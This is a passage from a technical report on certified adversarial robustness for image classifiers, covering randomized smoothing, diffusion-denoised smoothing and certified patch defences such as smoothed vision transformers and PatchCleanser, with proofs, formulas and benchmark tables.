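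Most small changes to the vectors match no real word, so the training covers many inputs that a user could never type. A real attacker can also rewrite the whole request, which moves the vectors much further than $\epsilon$. The training helps against such an attacker only if robustness to small vector changes carries over to this quite different attack, and developers can only find out whether it does by testing with real text.

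According to Zimmerli and colleagues, recent studies found that larger language models are not consistently more robust. The studies also found that, for a model of fixed size, extra computing currently helps the attacker more than the defender, but that the balance shifts towards the defender as models grow.

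## How does randomized smoothing give a guarantee?

Randomized smoothing classifies many copies of an input, each with random noise added, and returns the most common answer. If one class wins by a wide margin, there is a proof that no change to the input up to a certain l2 length can alter that answer.

Earlier researchers had proved weaker guarantees of this kind. *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter, 2019) proved the strongest guarantee that the vote shares alone allow.

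### The theorem

Start with any classifier $f$, known as the base classifier. The smoothed classifier $g$ returns the class that $f$ is most likely to give when Gaussian noise is added to the input:

$$g(x) = \arg\max_c \; \mathbb{P}\left(f(x+\varepsilon) = c\right), \qquad \varepsilon \sim \mathcal{N}(0, \sigma^2 I).$$

Randomized smoothing adds independent Gaussian noise with standard deviation $\sigma$ to every pixel value. Pixel values run from 0 to 1, so a $\sigma$ of 0.5 is heavy noise.

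Suppose that $f$ gives class A for a share $p_A$ of the noisy copies, and gives no other class for a share larger than $p_B$. Then $g$ returns class A for every altered input $x + \delta$ with an l2 norm $\|\delta\|_2$ below

$$R = \frac{\sigma}{2}\left(\Phi^{-1}(p_A) - \Phi^{-1}(p_B)\right).$$

The function $\Phi^{-1}$ is the inverse of the normal distribution function. It turns a probability into a number of standard deviations, so 0.5 becomes 0, 0.9 becomes 1.28 and 0.99 becomes 2.33. With two classes, $p_B$ is $1 - p_A$ and the radius simplifies to

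$$R = \sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p_A).$$

This form is also valid with more classes, because it assumes all the remaining votes go to one rival. With $\sigma = 0.5$ and $p_A = 0.9$, the radius is $0.5 \times 1.28 \approx 0.64$. A vote share of 0.99 raises it to 1.16, and a share of 0.6 lowers it to 0.13. For scale, a change with an l2 norm of 1 can move one pixel value across the full brightness range, or 1,000 values by 8/255 each.

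The theorem assumes nothing about how $f$ works, so it applies to networks of any size and design.

### Why it is true

The noisy copies of $x$ form a cloud centred on $x$, and those of $x + \delta$ form an identical cloud a short distance away. On an ImageNet image, noise with $\sigma = 0.5$ has a typical l2 length of about 194, so the two clouds almost coincide after a shift of 0.64. The defender knows only that $f$ classifies a share $p_A$ of the first cloud as A. The proof finds the smallest share of the second cloud that $f$ could classify as A.

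The worst possible $f$ would answer A at points that are relatively more common in the first cloud and B at points that are relatively more common in the second. This follows from the Neyman–Pearson lemma, a 1933 result about the best way to tell two distributions apart. For two Gaussian clouds of the same shape, the relative frequency of a point depends only on its position along the direction of $\delta$, so the worst $f$ has a flat boundary perpendicular to $\delta$.

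That reduces the problem to one dimension. The boundary must lie $\Phi^{-1}(p_A)$ standard deviations from the centre of the first cloud. The attack moves the centre $\|\delta\|_2/\sigma$ standard deviations closer to it, so the share of A falls to

$$\Phi\left(\Phi^{-1}(p_A) - \frac{\|\delta\|_2}{\sigma}\right).$$

Class A's share of the vote stays above one half as long as $\|\delta\|_2$ is less than $\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p_A)$. In the example, a change of length 0.4 moves the centre by 0.8 standard deviations, from 1.28 to 0.48, so class A keeps at least 68% of the vote.

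Cohen and colleagues also proved that the radius cannot be improved without knowing more about $f$. For any change $\delta$ longer than the radius, some base classifier has the same vote shares at $x$, but its smoothed version gives a different answer at $x + \delta$. A particular network may still be much more robust than its certificate shows. Cohen and colleagues constructed a smoothed classifier that gives the same answer everywhere, even though the formula certifies only an arbitrarily small radius.

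### From the theorem to a certificate

Nobody can compute $p_A$ exactly for a neural network, so the defender has to estimate it by sampling. The procedure of Cohen and colleagues has four steps:

1. Classify 100 noisy copies and take the most common class as the candidate.
2. Classify 100,000 fresh copies and count how many get the candidate class.
3. Compute from this count a lower bound on $p_A$ that is correct with a probability of at least 99.9%.
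4. If the bound is above one half, return the class and the radius $\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(\text{bound})$. Otherwise, abstain.

If 90,000 of the 100,000 copies agree, the bound on $p_A$ is about 0.897 and the radius is 0.63, almost the same as if $p_A$ were known to be 0.9. If 90 of 100 copies agree, the radius falls to just under 0.4. The certificate for any one input has up to a 0.1% chance of being wrong because of unlucky sampling.

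The number of samples also caps the radius. If all 100,000 copies agree, the lower bound is $0.001^{1/100{,}000} \approx 0.99993$, which gives a radius of about $3.8\sigma$. Even a classifier that always gives the same answer gets no more than this. The cap is about $3.2\sigma$ with 10,000 samples and only about $4.35\sigma$ with a million.

Certification took 15 seconds per CIFAR-10 image and 110 seconds per ImageNet image on an RTX 2080 Ti. Predicting a class without certifying a radius can use far fewer noisy copies of the image. With 100 copies, Cohen and colleagues classified an ImageNet image in 0.15 seconds. This faster procedure abstains unless the most common class has a statistically significant lead. It abstained on 12% of images with 100 copies, mostly ones that the smoothed classifier gets wrong anyway, and on 1% with 10,000 copies.

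Attackers can exploit this rule. A change shorter than $R$ cannot make another class win, but it can shrink the right class's lead so much that the quick version often abstains.

### Where adversarial training comes in

The radius is only useful if the base classifier classifies noisy images correctly, so Cohen and colleagues trained theirs on images with added noise. *Provably Robust Deep Learning via Adversarially Trained Smoothed Classifiers* (Salman, Yang and colleagues, 2019) added adversarial training. This leaves the proof and the certification procedure unchanged, but trains the base classifier so that the top class wins the vote by a larger margin.

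The attack targets the smoothed classifier. Let $F(x)_y$ be the probability that the base network gives the correct class. The attack looks for the image $x'$ within an l2 budget that maximises

$$J(x') = -\log \mathbb{E}_\varepsilon\left[F(x'+\varepsilon)_y\right].$$

The average over all possible noise has no usable formula, so the attack draws $m$ noise vectors and estimates the gradient as

$$\nabla_{x'} J(x') \approx -\,\frac{\nabla_{x'} F(x'+\varepsilon_1)_y + \dots + \nabla_{x'} F(x'+\varepsilon_m)_y}{F(x'+\varepsilon_1)_y + \dots + F(x'+\varepsilon_m)_y}.$$

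It then takes PGD steps with this gradient. Cohen and colleagues had tried a similar attack with the logarithm inside the average, and found it ineffective. To see why the order matters, suppose there are two noisy copies. One perturbation gives the correct class probabilities of 0.98 and 0.0001 on them, and another gives 0.3 on both. The average loss is 4.6 for the first perturbation and 1.2 for the second, so the older attack would produce the first. But the first leaves the correct class with an average probability of 0.49, while the second reduces it to 0.30. The first fools one copy but hardly affects the other, so it is less likely to change the result of the vote.

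For each training image, Salman and colleagues drew between one and eight noise vectors, ran a few attack steps, added the same noise vectors to the altered image, and trained on the results. The table gives the certified accuracy (in per cent) on CIFAR-10 at several l2 radii. The last row is for training that also used the 500,000 pseudo-labelled images collected by Carmon and colleagues.

| Training of the base classifier | 0.25 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 1.5 | 2.0 |
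|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noise only | 61 | 43 | 22 | 13 | 7 |
| Adversarial | 73 | 58 | 38 | 29 | 18 |
| Adversarial, extra images | 80 | 63 | 40 | 29 | 19 |

On ImageNet, adversarial training raised certified accuracy from 49% to 56% at a radius of 0.5, and from 19% to 28% at a radius of 2. Each figure is the best from many networks with different settings, so no single network achieves the best figure at every radius. Individual networks show the usual trade-off between certified and clean accuracy. With $\sigma = 0.5$ on CIFAR-10, one adversarially trained network had a certified accuracy of 34% at a radius of 1, compared with 23% for a network trained with noise alone, but its clean accuracy was 56% instead of 65%.

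Ordinary adversarial training of the base network gave lower certified accuracy, even with noise added to the adversarial images, because its attack is designed to change the network's answer on one image rather than the vote over many noisy copies. Training on ImageNet took two to six days on four V100 GPUs, depending on whether it included the attack.

### Removing the noise first

A defender can also remove the noise before classification instead of training the classifier on noisy inputs. Researchers first trained denoisers for this purpose, with modest results. Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues (2022), in *(Certified!!) Adversarial Robustness for Free!*, used existing diffusion models, which are very good at this task because they learn to remove noise of every strength.

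The only adjustment is to match the two kinds of noise. Smoothing adds noise to the image, while a diffusion model at step $t$ expects an image of the form $\sqrt{\alpha_t}\,x$ plus noise with variance $1 - \alpha_t$. If the defender multiplies the noisy image by $\sqrt{\alpha_t}$, the two match when

$$\sigma^2 = \frac{1-\alpha_t}{\alpha_t}.$$

The defender finds the step that satisfies this equation, runs the denoiser once, and gives the result to an ordinary classifier. The denoiser and the classifier together form the base classifier $f$, so the theorem applies unchanged.

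Running the full chain of denoising steps would give a sharper but less faithful picture, because each step adds new noise and fills in missing detail that sometimes belongs to another class. A newer sampler that adds no noise between steps avoids much of this problem. At the heaviest noise tested on CIFAR-10, it raised a WideResNet's accuracy on the denoised images from 35.8% to 53.8%, but it ran the diffusion model 35 times for each copy.

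The table compares this method on ImageNet with Cohen and colleagues' noise-trained ResNet-50. BEiT is a large vision transformer. All figures after the noise level are percentages, and the last five columns give certified accuracy at the stated l2 radius.

| Base classifier | $\sigma$ | Clean | 0.5 | 1.0 | 1.5 | 2.0 | 3.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 0.25 | 67 | 49 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
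| ResNet-50 | 0.5 | 57 | 46 | 37 | 29 | 0 | 0 |
| ResNet-50 | 1.0 | 44 | 38 | 33 | 26 | 19 | 12 |
| Diffusion model and BEiT | 0.25 | 82.8 | 71.1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Diffusion model and BEiT | 0.5 | 77.1 | 67.8 | 54.3 | 38.1 | 0 | 0 |
| Diffusion model and BEiT | 1.0 | 60.0 | 50.0 | 42.0 | 35.5 | 29.5 | 13.1 |

More noise gives a larger radius for the same vote share, but it also hides more of the object, which lowers both clean accuracy and the vote share. The zeros in the table occur because the number of samples limits the radius that can be certified. With 100,000 samples and a $\sigma$ of 0.25, no certified radius can exceed 0.95, so accuracy at a radius of 1 is zero however good the classifier is. Anyone who deploys a smoothed classifier has to choose one row of the table in advance.

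At a radius of 0.5, the diffusion method beat the best earlier result by 14 points, and at 1.0 by about ten. Another method is slightly ahead at 1.5 and 2.0 in Carlini and colleagues' comparison, although they write that the diffusion method is the best at every radius up to 2. At 3.0 the diffusion method is ten points behind, probably because diffusion models add content that wasn't in the original when an image is extremely noisy.

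BEiT has 305 million parameters and was trained on extra data, which accounts for part of the gain. A CIFAR-10 experiment isolates the effect of the data. With a diffusion model and a WideResNet trained on CIFAR-10 alone, certified accuracy at a radius of 0.25 was 70.6%, about the same as for the best earlier method without extra data. Fine-tuning the WideResNet on denoised images raised this to 76.7%.

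Fine-tuning helps because denoised images differ slightly from ordinary photographs. *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift* (2025) applies adversarial training to this difference by finding the most damaging shifts that denoising could cause and training on them. This gave the best certified accuracy yet for diffusion-denoised smoothing.

The larger models make each vote slow. On CIFAR-10, an A100 GPU processed 825 noisy copies a second, so 100,000 copies take about two minutes. For ImageNet, Carlini and colleagues report 1.5 seconds per image in batches of 32. At that rate, the 10,000 copies behind one certificate would take over four hours, or about eight minutes if the figure is for a whole batch.

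### Guarantees in the l-infinity norm

Gaussian smoothing gives weak guarantees against an attacker who can change every pixel value slightly. An ImageNet image has 150,528 values, so an l2 radius of 0.64 spread evenly across them allows each to change by only $0.64/\sqrt{150{,}528} \approx 0.0017$, or about 0.4/255. The usual ImageNet budget is 4/255, about ten times as large.

Covering an l-infinity budget $\epsilon$ on an image with $d$ values takes a certified l2 radius of $\epsilon\sqrt{d}$, which is 6.1 for a budget of 4/255 on ImageNet. Since the radius is capped at $3.8\sigma$ even when every noisy copy gets the same answer, the noise would need a standard deviation of at least 1.6, more than the entire brightness range. No larger radius than $R$ can be proved from the vote shares alone, because for every change longer than $R$, there is some base classifier with the same shares whose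 smoothed prediction would change.

Increasing the resolution alone leaves the l-infinity guarantee about the same, though it is small to begin with. Averaging each 4 by 4 block of a 224 by 224 image gives a 56 by 56 image with a quarter of the noise. A larger version of the same picture can therefore tolerate noise that grows in proportion to its side length, which offsets the growth in $\sqrt{d}$.

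Using this conversion, Salman and colleagues certified 68.2% of CIFAR-10 images at 2/255 and 38.2% of ImageNet images at 1/255. Their l2 results also imply a certified accuracy of about 25% on CIFAR-10 at the standard budget of 8/255. Cohen and colleagues suspected that other kinds of noise might suit other norms. *Random Smoothing Might Be Unable to Certify ℓ∞ Robustness for High-Dimensional Images*, a 2020 paper by Blum, Dick and colleagues, casts doubt on this for l-infinity.

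Training with interval bounds is a more direct way to get l-infinity guarantees. The method starts with the range of values that each pixel could take under attack, then calculates the range for each unit in the next layer, and so on up to the class scores. Training lowers the loss for the worst combination of scores in these final ranges. This loss is an upper limit on the loss from any allowed change, including changes that PGD may miss. The limit may be too high, because the method doesn't track how units depend on each other and so makes the ranges too wide. Suppose $a$ and $b$ both lie between 0.4 and 0.6. One layer computes $a + b$, between 0.8 and 1.2, and $a - b$, between −0.2 and 0.2. If the next layer adds these two, the true result is $2a$, between 0.8 and 1.2, but the interval method gives 0.6 to 1.4. Such errors build up over many layers, and a network has to be simple to keep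 its ranges narrow. In the comparison by Salman and colleagues, an interval-trained network had a certified accuracy of 50.0% at 2/255 and a clean accuracy of 70.2%, against 68.2% and 86.2% for smoothing, though some of their smoothed networks had extra training data. The interval proof is certain, however, and takes about as much computing as a pass or two through the network. Proofs about the network itself can also do better than smoothing at larger budgets. The five-layer CIFAR-10 network at the start of this report has a certified accuracy of 32.24% at 8/255, compared with 25% for smoothing.

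### A noise level for each image

Some images remain recognisable under heavy noise and others do not, so a single $\sigma$ suits only some of them. The defender cannot just pick the best $\sigma$ for each input, because the theorem compares votes under the same noise, and an attacker's change to the input might alter the choice of $\sigma$. Sun, Mao and Vechev (2025) proved in *Dual Randomized Smoothing* that the guarantee still holds if $\sigma$ stays constant within the certified radius of the input.

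To ensure this, they use smoothing twice. One smoothed classifier chooses $\sigma$ from a short list, and its choice cannot change within a certified radius. A second classifies the image using that $\sigma$ and has its own certified radius. The final radius is the smaller of the two. Each certificate is allowed a 0.05% chance of error, which keeps the total within the permitted 0.1%. The proofs have been checked by computer in the Lean proof language.

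The table shows certified accuracy on ImageNet for $\sigma = 0.5$ and $\sigma = 1.0$. The dual method includes fine-tuning the classifier, unlike the fixed versions.

| Noise | Clean | 0.5 | 1.0 | 1.5 | 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed, $\sigma = 0.5$ | 74.4 | 64.4 | 52.4 | 34.8 | 0.0 |
| Fixed, $\sigma = 1.0$ | 56.0 | 47.8 | 37.4 | 29.4 | 24.0 |
| Dual | 74.0 | 60.6 | 48.0 | 33.6 | 17.0 |

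At the radii where a fixed $\sigma$ of 0.5 works well, the dual method certifies a few percentage points fewer images, but it still certifies 17% at a radius of 2. It takes 22.6 seconds per CIFAR-10 image instead of 14.1. The guarantee is as strong as with a fixed $\sigma$, so the dual method is a good choice for a defender who does not know which radius will matter.

### Faster certificates

The thousands of noisy copies are the main obstacle to using smoothing in practice. *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (Lin, Mazumder and colleagues, 2026) replaces them with a calculation. It approximates the network near the input by a linear function and works out how noise would spread the class scores. It then fits a Dirichlet distribution, a standard distribution over lists of probabilities, and samples from that, which needs no passes through the network. The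 time per image fell from 9.8 to 0.7 seconds on CIFAR-10, and from 691 to 1.4 seconds for a small network on a Raspberry Pi 4.

The accuracies that Lin and colleagues report are hard to accept as guarantees. Their method uses networks trained without noise. When they applied ordinary smoothing to such a network with $\sigma = 0.5$, it classified only 8.4% of CIFAR-10 images correctly and certified none at a radius of 1. For the same setting, they report 85.4% accuracy and 75.2% certified accuracy with their method. These figures must therefore be for something other than the smoothed classifier in the theorem.

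The method's radius is better treated as a fast estimate than as a proof, because the argument has two gaps. The confidence bound covers only the random error from sampling the Dirichlet distribution, not the difference between that distribution and the real network. The linear approximation also changes with the input, while the theorem needs the same base classifier for the original and the altered image. The reported figure of 81.1% of images certified at an l2 radius of 0.5 is also hard to reconcile with known attacks. The method's answer will usually match that of the undefended network, and attacks with an l2 budget of 0.5 fool most undefended networks on nearly every image.

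Zargarbashi, Akhondzadeh and Bojchevski (2026), in *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?*, offer an explicitly weaker guarantee. They replace the slow certificate with a quick test, such as whether the network's confidence on one noisy copy exceeds a threshold. They set the threshold using a calibration set of unlabelled images from the same source as the images the system will receive. They prove that, on average, at most 5% of future inputs will both pass the test and have an answer that the attacker has changed.

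On ImageNet, at the small l2 radius of 0.14, ordinary smoothing certified 70.1% of images using 2,000 network passes per image. The faster test approved 56.1% using 51 passes, 50 of them to choose the class. When Zargarbashi and colleagues ran the full certificate on every image that the test rejected, the share rose to 72.4%, with an average of 829 passes per image. This combined share can exceed that of ordinary smoothing because the test may approve some images without a proof of robustness.

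This guarantee limits the overall error rate, not the rate for any particular image or class, so two thirds of the permitted errors could fall on a single kind of object. It also requires that the images, before any attack, come from the same source as the calibration set. If an attacker can choose which images to alter, they could pick those on which the test fails, and the 5% limit would no longer apply.

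## How do smoothed vision transformers certify against patches?

Gaussian smoothing does not cover patch attacks, in which the attacker can change one small region of an image in any way. Changes to a 32 by 32 pixel patch of a colour image can have an l2 norm of up to 55, while useful Gaussian certificates extend only to about 3. Defences without a proof have a poor record against patches. *(De)Randomized Smoothing for Certifiable Defense against Patch Attacks* (Levine and Feizi, 2020) describes one such defence, which had the best practical result on ImageNet until a new attack reduced its accuracy to 14%. Adversarial training on patches gives no proof either.

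Derandomized smoothing relies on the patch being small. It classifies an image many times, each time from a different narrow strip, and takes a vote. The patch can affect only the votes from strips that overlap it.

### Voting over columns

The method keeps one vertical column of the image, $b$ pixels wide, and masks everything else. A base classifier predicts the class from that column. The method repeats this with the column starting at each pixel across the image's width, wrapping around to the left edge when the column runs past the right. An image 224 pixels wide therefore gives 224 votes, and the class with the most votes is the final prediction.

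The base classifier trains on images that are masked except for a column at a random position. Each image keeps its original label, and training uses no adversarial examples. The certificate holds even if the base classifier is very easy to fool, because the proof assumes that the attacker controls every vote whose column touches the patch.

To count those votes, suppose the patch is $m$ pixels wide and covers horizontal positions $i$ to $i+m-1$. A column that starts at $x$ covers positions $x$ to $x+b-1$. The two overlap if $x$ is anywhere from $i-b+1$ to $i+m-1$, which is $m+b-1$ starting positions. At worst, the attacker moves all of these votes from the winning class to the runner-up, so the winner loses $m+b-1$ votes and the runner-up gains as many. The answer cannot change if

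$$n_{\text{winner}} - n_{\text{runner-up}} > 2(m+b-1).$$

With columns 19 pixels wide, a 32-by-32-pixel patch (2% of the image) touches at most $32 + 19 - 1 = 50$ of them, so the winning class must lead by more than 100 votes. If only two classes get votes, the winner needs at least 163 of the 224. If the losing votes are spread over many classes, 130 votes against 25 for the runner-up is enough.

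The rule also works on new, unlabelled images. If the lead exceeds 100, replacing any 32-pixel patch with the original pixels would not change the answer. A system can therefore flag the answers that no such patch could have altered, though the lead doesn't show whether they are correct.

The count uses every column position, so it has no sampling error and the certificate is certain, unlike a Gaussian one. On CIFAR-10, with patches of 5 by 5 pixels, exact counting also raised certified accuracy from 50.4% for randomly sampled columns to 57.4%. It needs 32 passes per image on this dataset, compared with 10,000 or more for the random method that Levine and Feizi started from.

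### Why columns?

That older method keeps a random scatter of single pixels, which protects against an attacker who can change any few pixels but is wasteful against a patch. Levine and Feizi give the example of an 8 by 8 image with a 3 by 3 patch. Four scattered pixels have a 46% chance of including at least one from the patch. A 2 by 2 block has a 25% chance, because neighbouring pixels tend to be either all inside the patch or all outside it.

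Columns work better than square blocks, even when a patch can affect the same share of votes. On ImageNet, a 32-pixel patch touches about 22% of 75-by-75-pixel blocks and about 22% of 19-pixel-wide columns. Each block shows the classifier more of the image, 5,625 pixels against 4,256 for a column. But in later tests with a large vision transformer, even the best block settings certified up to five percentage points fewer images than columns, possibly because a full-height column usually crosses the object, while many blocks contain only background.

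Levine and Feizi also let the base classifier vote for every class that scores above a threshold, so it can vote for several classes or none. This raised certified accuracy from 22.2% to 53.2% on MNIST, where many columns are completely black, but by less than a percentage point on CIFAR-10.

On CIFAR-10, derandomized smoothing had 83.8% clean accuracy and 57.6% certified accuracy against 5 by 5 patches. The first certified patch defence, which used interval bounds, had 47.8% and 30.3%. Derandomized smoothing was also the first of the two to work on ImageNet, but with only 44.6% clean accuracy and 13.9% certified accuracy against patches covering about 2% of the image.

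### What a transformer adds

In *Certified Patch Robustness via Smoothed Vision Transformers*, Salman, Jain and colleagues (2021) kept the vote and its proof but replaced the ResNet base classifier with a ViT. They expected a ViT to classify masked images better because attention can relate any two visible parts of the column from the first layer on, while a convolutional network combines neighbouring pixels gradually and also has to process the blank area.

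A ViT can also skip the blank area. It divides a 224 by 224 pixel image into a 14 by 14 grid of tokens. A column 19 pixels wide touches two or three of the grid's columns, so only 28 or 42 of the 196 tokens contain anything visible. Salman and colleagues add position information to every token before dropping the fully masked ones. This information still shows where each remaining token came from in the image, and the network's accuracy barely changes.

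An undefended ViT-B, the largest transformer tested, classifies 1,024 images in 0.95 seconds on an A100 GPU, so running it 224 times on full images would take about 213 seconds. Dropping the masked tokens reduces this to 31.5 seconds. A smoothed ResNet-18 takes longer, at 39.8 seconds, although ViT-B has about seven times as many parameters.

Training is also quick. Salman and colleagues took networks pretrained on ordinary ImageNet images and fine-tuned them on masked images for 30 passes through the data. The largest, a convolutional network, took about two days on a single V100 GPU, and the smallest took a few hours.

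### Using every tenth column

Neighbouring columns show almost the same strip, so many of the 224 votes are redundant. Salman and colleagues tried only every tenth position, which left 23 votes and cut the time for ViT-B from 31.5 to 3.2 seconds. Clean accuracy fell by one point, from 69.3% to 68.3%.

The certified accuracy of this version is 36.9% against patches covering 1% of the image and also 36.9% against patches covering 2%. Rounding in the vote rule explains why. If the columns start $s$ pixels apart, a patch touches at most

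$$\left\lceil \frac{m+b-1}{s} \right\rceil$$

of them, where the brackets mean rounding up. The table applies this to columns 19 pixels wide and ten pixels apart.

| Share of image | Patch width | $m+b-1$ | Columns touched | Lead must exceed | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 23 | 41 | 5 | 10 | 36.9 |
| 2% | 32 | 50 | 5 | 10 | 36.9 |
| 3% | 39 | 57 | 6 | 12 | 31.4 |

The two smaller patches touch the same number of columns, so they require the same lead and the same images pass.

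The appendix of Salman and colleagues' paper gives the count as $\lceil (m+s-1)/s \rceil$, which omits the column width $b$ and is probably a misprint. For $s = 1$, this formula gives $m$ instead of $m+b-1$. For $s = 10$, it gives 4, 5 and 5 columns for the three patch sizes, so the results for 2% and 3% patches would be the ones that match.

The ten-pixel spacing also causes a small problem at the edge of the image, because 224 is not a multiple of ten. If the positions are 0, 10, 20 and so on up to 220, and columns wrap round, a 32-pixel patch at the left edge touches six columns, those starting at 210, 220, 0, 10, 20 and 30. A strict certificate would then need a lead of more than 12, and the figure for 2% patches would drop to 31.4%. A spacing that divides 224 evenly, such as eight pixels, avoids this.

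### Results on ImageNet

The table gives Salman and colleagues' results in per cent, with times in seconds for 1,024 images. ViT-S is a smaller transformer, and WRN-101-2 is a wide ResNet.

| Network | Column width | Clean | Certified, 1% | Certified, 2% | Certified, 3% | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, undefended | – | 76.1 | – | – | – | 0.67 |
| ViT-B, undefended | – | 81.8 | – | – | – | 0.95 |
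| ResNet-50 | 19 | 51.5 | 22.8 | 18.3 | 15.3 | 149.5 |
| ViT-S | 19 | 63.5 | 36.8 | 31.6 | 27.9 | 14.0 |
| WRN-101-2 | 19 | 61.4 | 33.3 | 28.1 | 24.1 | 694.5 |
| ViT-B | 19 | 69.3 | 43.8 | 38.3 | 34.3 | 31.5 |
| ViT-B | 37 | 73.2 | 43.0 | 38.2 | 34.1 | 58.7 |
| ViT-B, every tenth | 19 | 68.3 | 36.9 | 36.9 | 31.4 | 3.2 |
| ViT-B, every tenth | 37 | 72.6 | 41.3 | 36.1 | 30.8 | 5.9 |

Wider columns improve clean accuracy with almost no loss of certified accuracy. At a width of 37, a 32-pixel patch touches 68 columns, so the lead must exceed 136 votes instead of 100. But the base classifier gets nearly twice as much of the image and casts more correct votes, which makes up for the stricter rule. On CIFAR-10, however, where images are 32 pixels wide, certified accuracy falls steeply once columns are wider than 4 pixels. The best ViT-B on that dataset has 90.8% clean accuracy and 67.6% certified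 accuracy against 4 by 4 patches.

ViT-B with 37-pixel columns certifies 38.2% of images against 2% patches, more than twice the 18.3% of the smoothed ResNet-50 with 19-pixel columns. Much of that difference comes from factors other than attention, since ViT-B has over three times as many parameters. Comparisons between networks of similar size with the same column width are fairer. In these, ViT-S beats ResNet-50 by 13.3 points, and ViT-B beats the somewhat larger WRN-101-2 by 10.2.

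These comparisons still favour the transformers, because a training width of 19 pixels suits them better. When Salman and colleagues trained a ResNet-50 on 37-pixel columns, its certified accuracy rose to 27%, about six points below the best ViT-S. ResNets also overfit badly to masked images unless training stops early. Even without the defence, the ViT-S was nearly four points more accurate than the ResNet-50.

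The effect of architecture looks even smaller in a replication. Chen, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Practical Certifiable Patch Defense with Vision Transformer*, trained smoothed networks for 120 passes with a different optimiser. With 37-pixel columns, their ViT-B certified 31.9% of images against 2% patches, while a ResNeXt-101, a convolutional network of about the same size, certified 36.7%. Whether a transformer certifies more images therefore seems to depend on the training recipe. The transformer's speed advantage is much more reliable. In the same comparison, the ViT-B took 137 seconds per 1,024 images and the ResNeXt took 568.

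### Is it close to an ordinary network?

Salman and colleagues describe their smoothed transformers as comparable to standard networks in accuracy and speed. For accuracy, they compare a smoothed ViT-B (73.2%) with an undefended ResNet-50 (76.1%). A user who can run the smoothed ViT-B could also run an undefended one, which reaches 81.8%, so the defence lowers accuracy by 8.6 points.

The most accurate version, with 73.2% clean accuracy, takes 58.7 seconds per 1,024 images, about 62 times as long as the undefended ViT-B. The fastest takes 3.2 seconds, about 3.3 times as long as the undefended network, but is 13.5 points less accurate. I think the best compromise is the version in the last row of the table, which uses 37-pixel columns at every tenth position. It loses 9.2 points of clean accuracy, takes about six times as long as the undefended network, and certifies 36.1% of images against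 2% patches, subject to the edge problem above.

Whether that is worth it depends on how likely patch attacks are. Salman and colleagues show in the published version of their paper that simple patches easily break both transformers and convolutional networks when they are undefended. But even the smoothed ViT-B certifies only about half of the images it classifies correctly. For the other half, there may be a patch that changes the answer.

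### Better training for the same vote

Two later defences keep the column vote and improve the base classifier. ECViT, by Chen and colleagues, trains the transformer to reconstruct masked parts of the image in three increasingly difficult stages. The network first receives about 60% of the image and reconstructs all of it, then receives 30% and reconstructs 60%, and finally receives one column and reconstructs the 30% around it. ECViT also computes attention separately within each column, so one pass can process several columns at once.

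With 37-pixel columns, ECViT reaches 78.6% clean accuracy and 41.7% certified accuracy against 2% patches. Its certified accuracy is 9.8 points higher than that of Chen and colleagues' own smoothed ViT-B, but only 3.5 points higher than that of Salman and colleagues' version. ECViT takes 40.5 seconds per 1,024 images on a V100, including data preparation, while Chen and colleagues' own baseline takes 137 seconds, about 3.4 times as long. Salman and colleagues' times aren't directly comparable because they used a faster GPU and excluded data preparation.

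*ViP*, by Li, Zhang and Xie, starts from a masked autoencoder, a transformer pretrained to reconstruct images from a few visible tokens. It is then fine-tuned in the same way as Salman and colleagues' model, so the results can be compared directly. With 37-pixel columns, clean accuracy rises from 73.2% to 75.8% and certified accuracy from 38.2% to 40.4%. A larger version with 19-pixel columns at every fifth position reaches 45.4% certified accuracy and 74.1% clean accuracy.

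### Masking out the patch

A column 19 pixels wide shows the classifier less than a tenth of the image. *PatchCleanser* (Xiang, Mahloujifar and Mittal, 2021) instead shows it most of the image and hides only enough to cover the patch. Because the patch's location is unknown, the method uses 36 overlapping square masks in a 6 by 6 grid, so that at least one mask completely covers the patch wherever it is. For 32-pixel patches on ImageNet, each mask is 64 pixels wide and hides about 8% of the image.

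The defence works as follows:

1. Classify the image 36 times, once with each mask. If all the answers agree, return that answer.
2. Otherwise, take each answer that disagrees with the majority, keep its mask in place, and add every mask in turn as a second one. If all 36 of these new answers agree with the first, return it.
3. If no minority answer passes this test, return the majority answer.

The certificate requires the network to classify the clean image correctly under every possible pair of masks. If it does and an attacker adds a patch, one of the first masks covers the patch and the network classifies that masked image correctly, so the 36 predictions can't all be the same wrong class. A wrong minority prediction fails the second step, because one of the second masks covers the patch and restores the correct prediction, so the second-step predictions aren't all the same. If the correct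 prediction is in the minority, it passes the second step, because the first mask already covers the patch and the prediction stays correct whatever the second mask hides. The defence therefore always returns the correct class.

PatchCleanser can use any classifier. With a ViT that has 84.8% accuracy undefended, it has 83.9% clean accuracy and 62.1% certified accuracy against patches covering 2% of the image. Its certified accuracy is far above that of the column methods. The table compares the defences on ImageNet.

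| Defence | Clean | Certified, 2% patch | Patch size needed in advance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smoothed ViT-B, width 37 | 73.2 | 38.2 | No |
| ViP, base model, width 37 | 75.8 | 40.4 | No |
| ECViT-B, width 37 | 78.6 | 41.7 | No |
| ViP, large model, width 19, every fifth | 74.1 | 45.4 | No |
| PatchCleanser with a ResNet | 81.6 | 53.0 | Yes |
| PatchCleanser with a ViT | 83.9 | 62.1 | Yes |

The better network explains only part of the difference, since PatchCleanser with a ResNet also beats every column method. PatchCleanser's main weakness is that the defender must choose the mask size before seeing the image, and the proof fails if the patch is larger than expected. With column voting, the votes are the same for every patch size, and only the required lead changes. Overestimating the patch size is fairly safe with PatchCleanser, though. When Xiang and colleagues planned for a patch with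 four times the true area, clean accuracy hardly changed, and certified accuracy fell gradually but stayed above that of all earlier defences.

PatchCleanser took 0.67 seconds per image, one image at a time, compared with 4.74 seconds for derandomized smoothing with a ResNet. Counting passes makes it easier to compare with smoothed transformers. On a clean image where all the masks agree, PatchCleanser needs 36 full passes. The smoothed ViT-B needs the equivalent of about 33 with 19-pixel columns, or about three when it uses every tenth position. PatchCleanser can need almost 1,300 passes when many masks disagree, so an attacker who can't change its answer might still slow it down. With fewer masks, it took 0.08 seconds per image and had 82.7% clean accuracy, but its certified accuracy fell to 44.3%.

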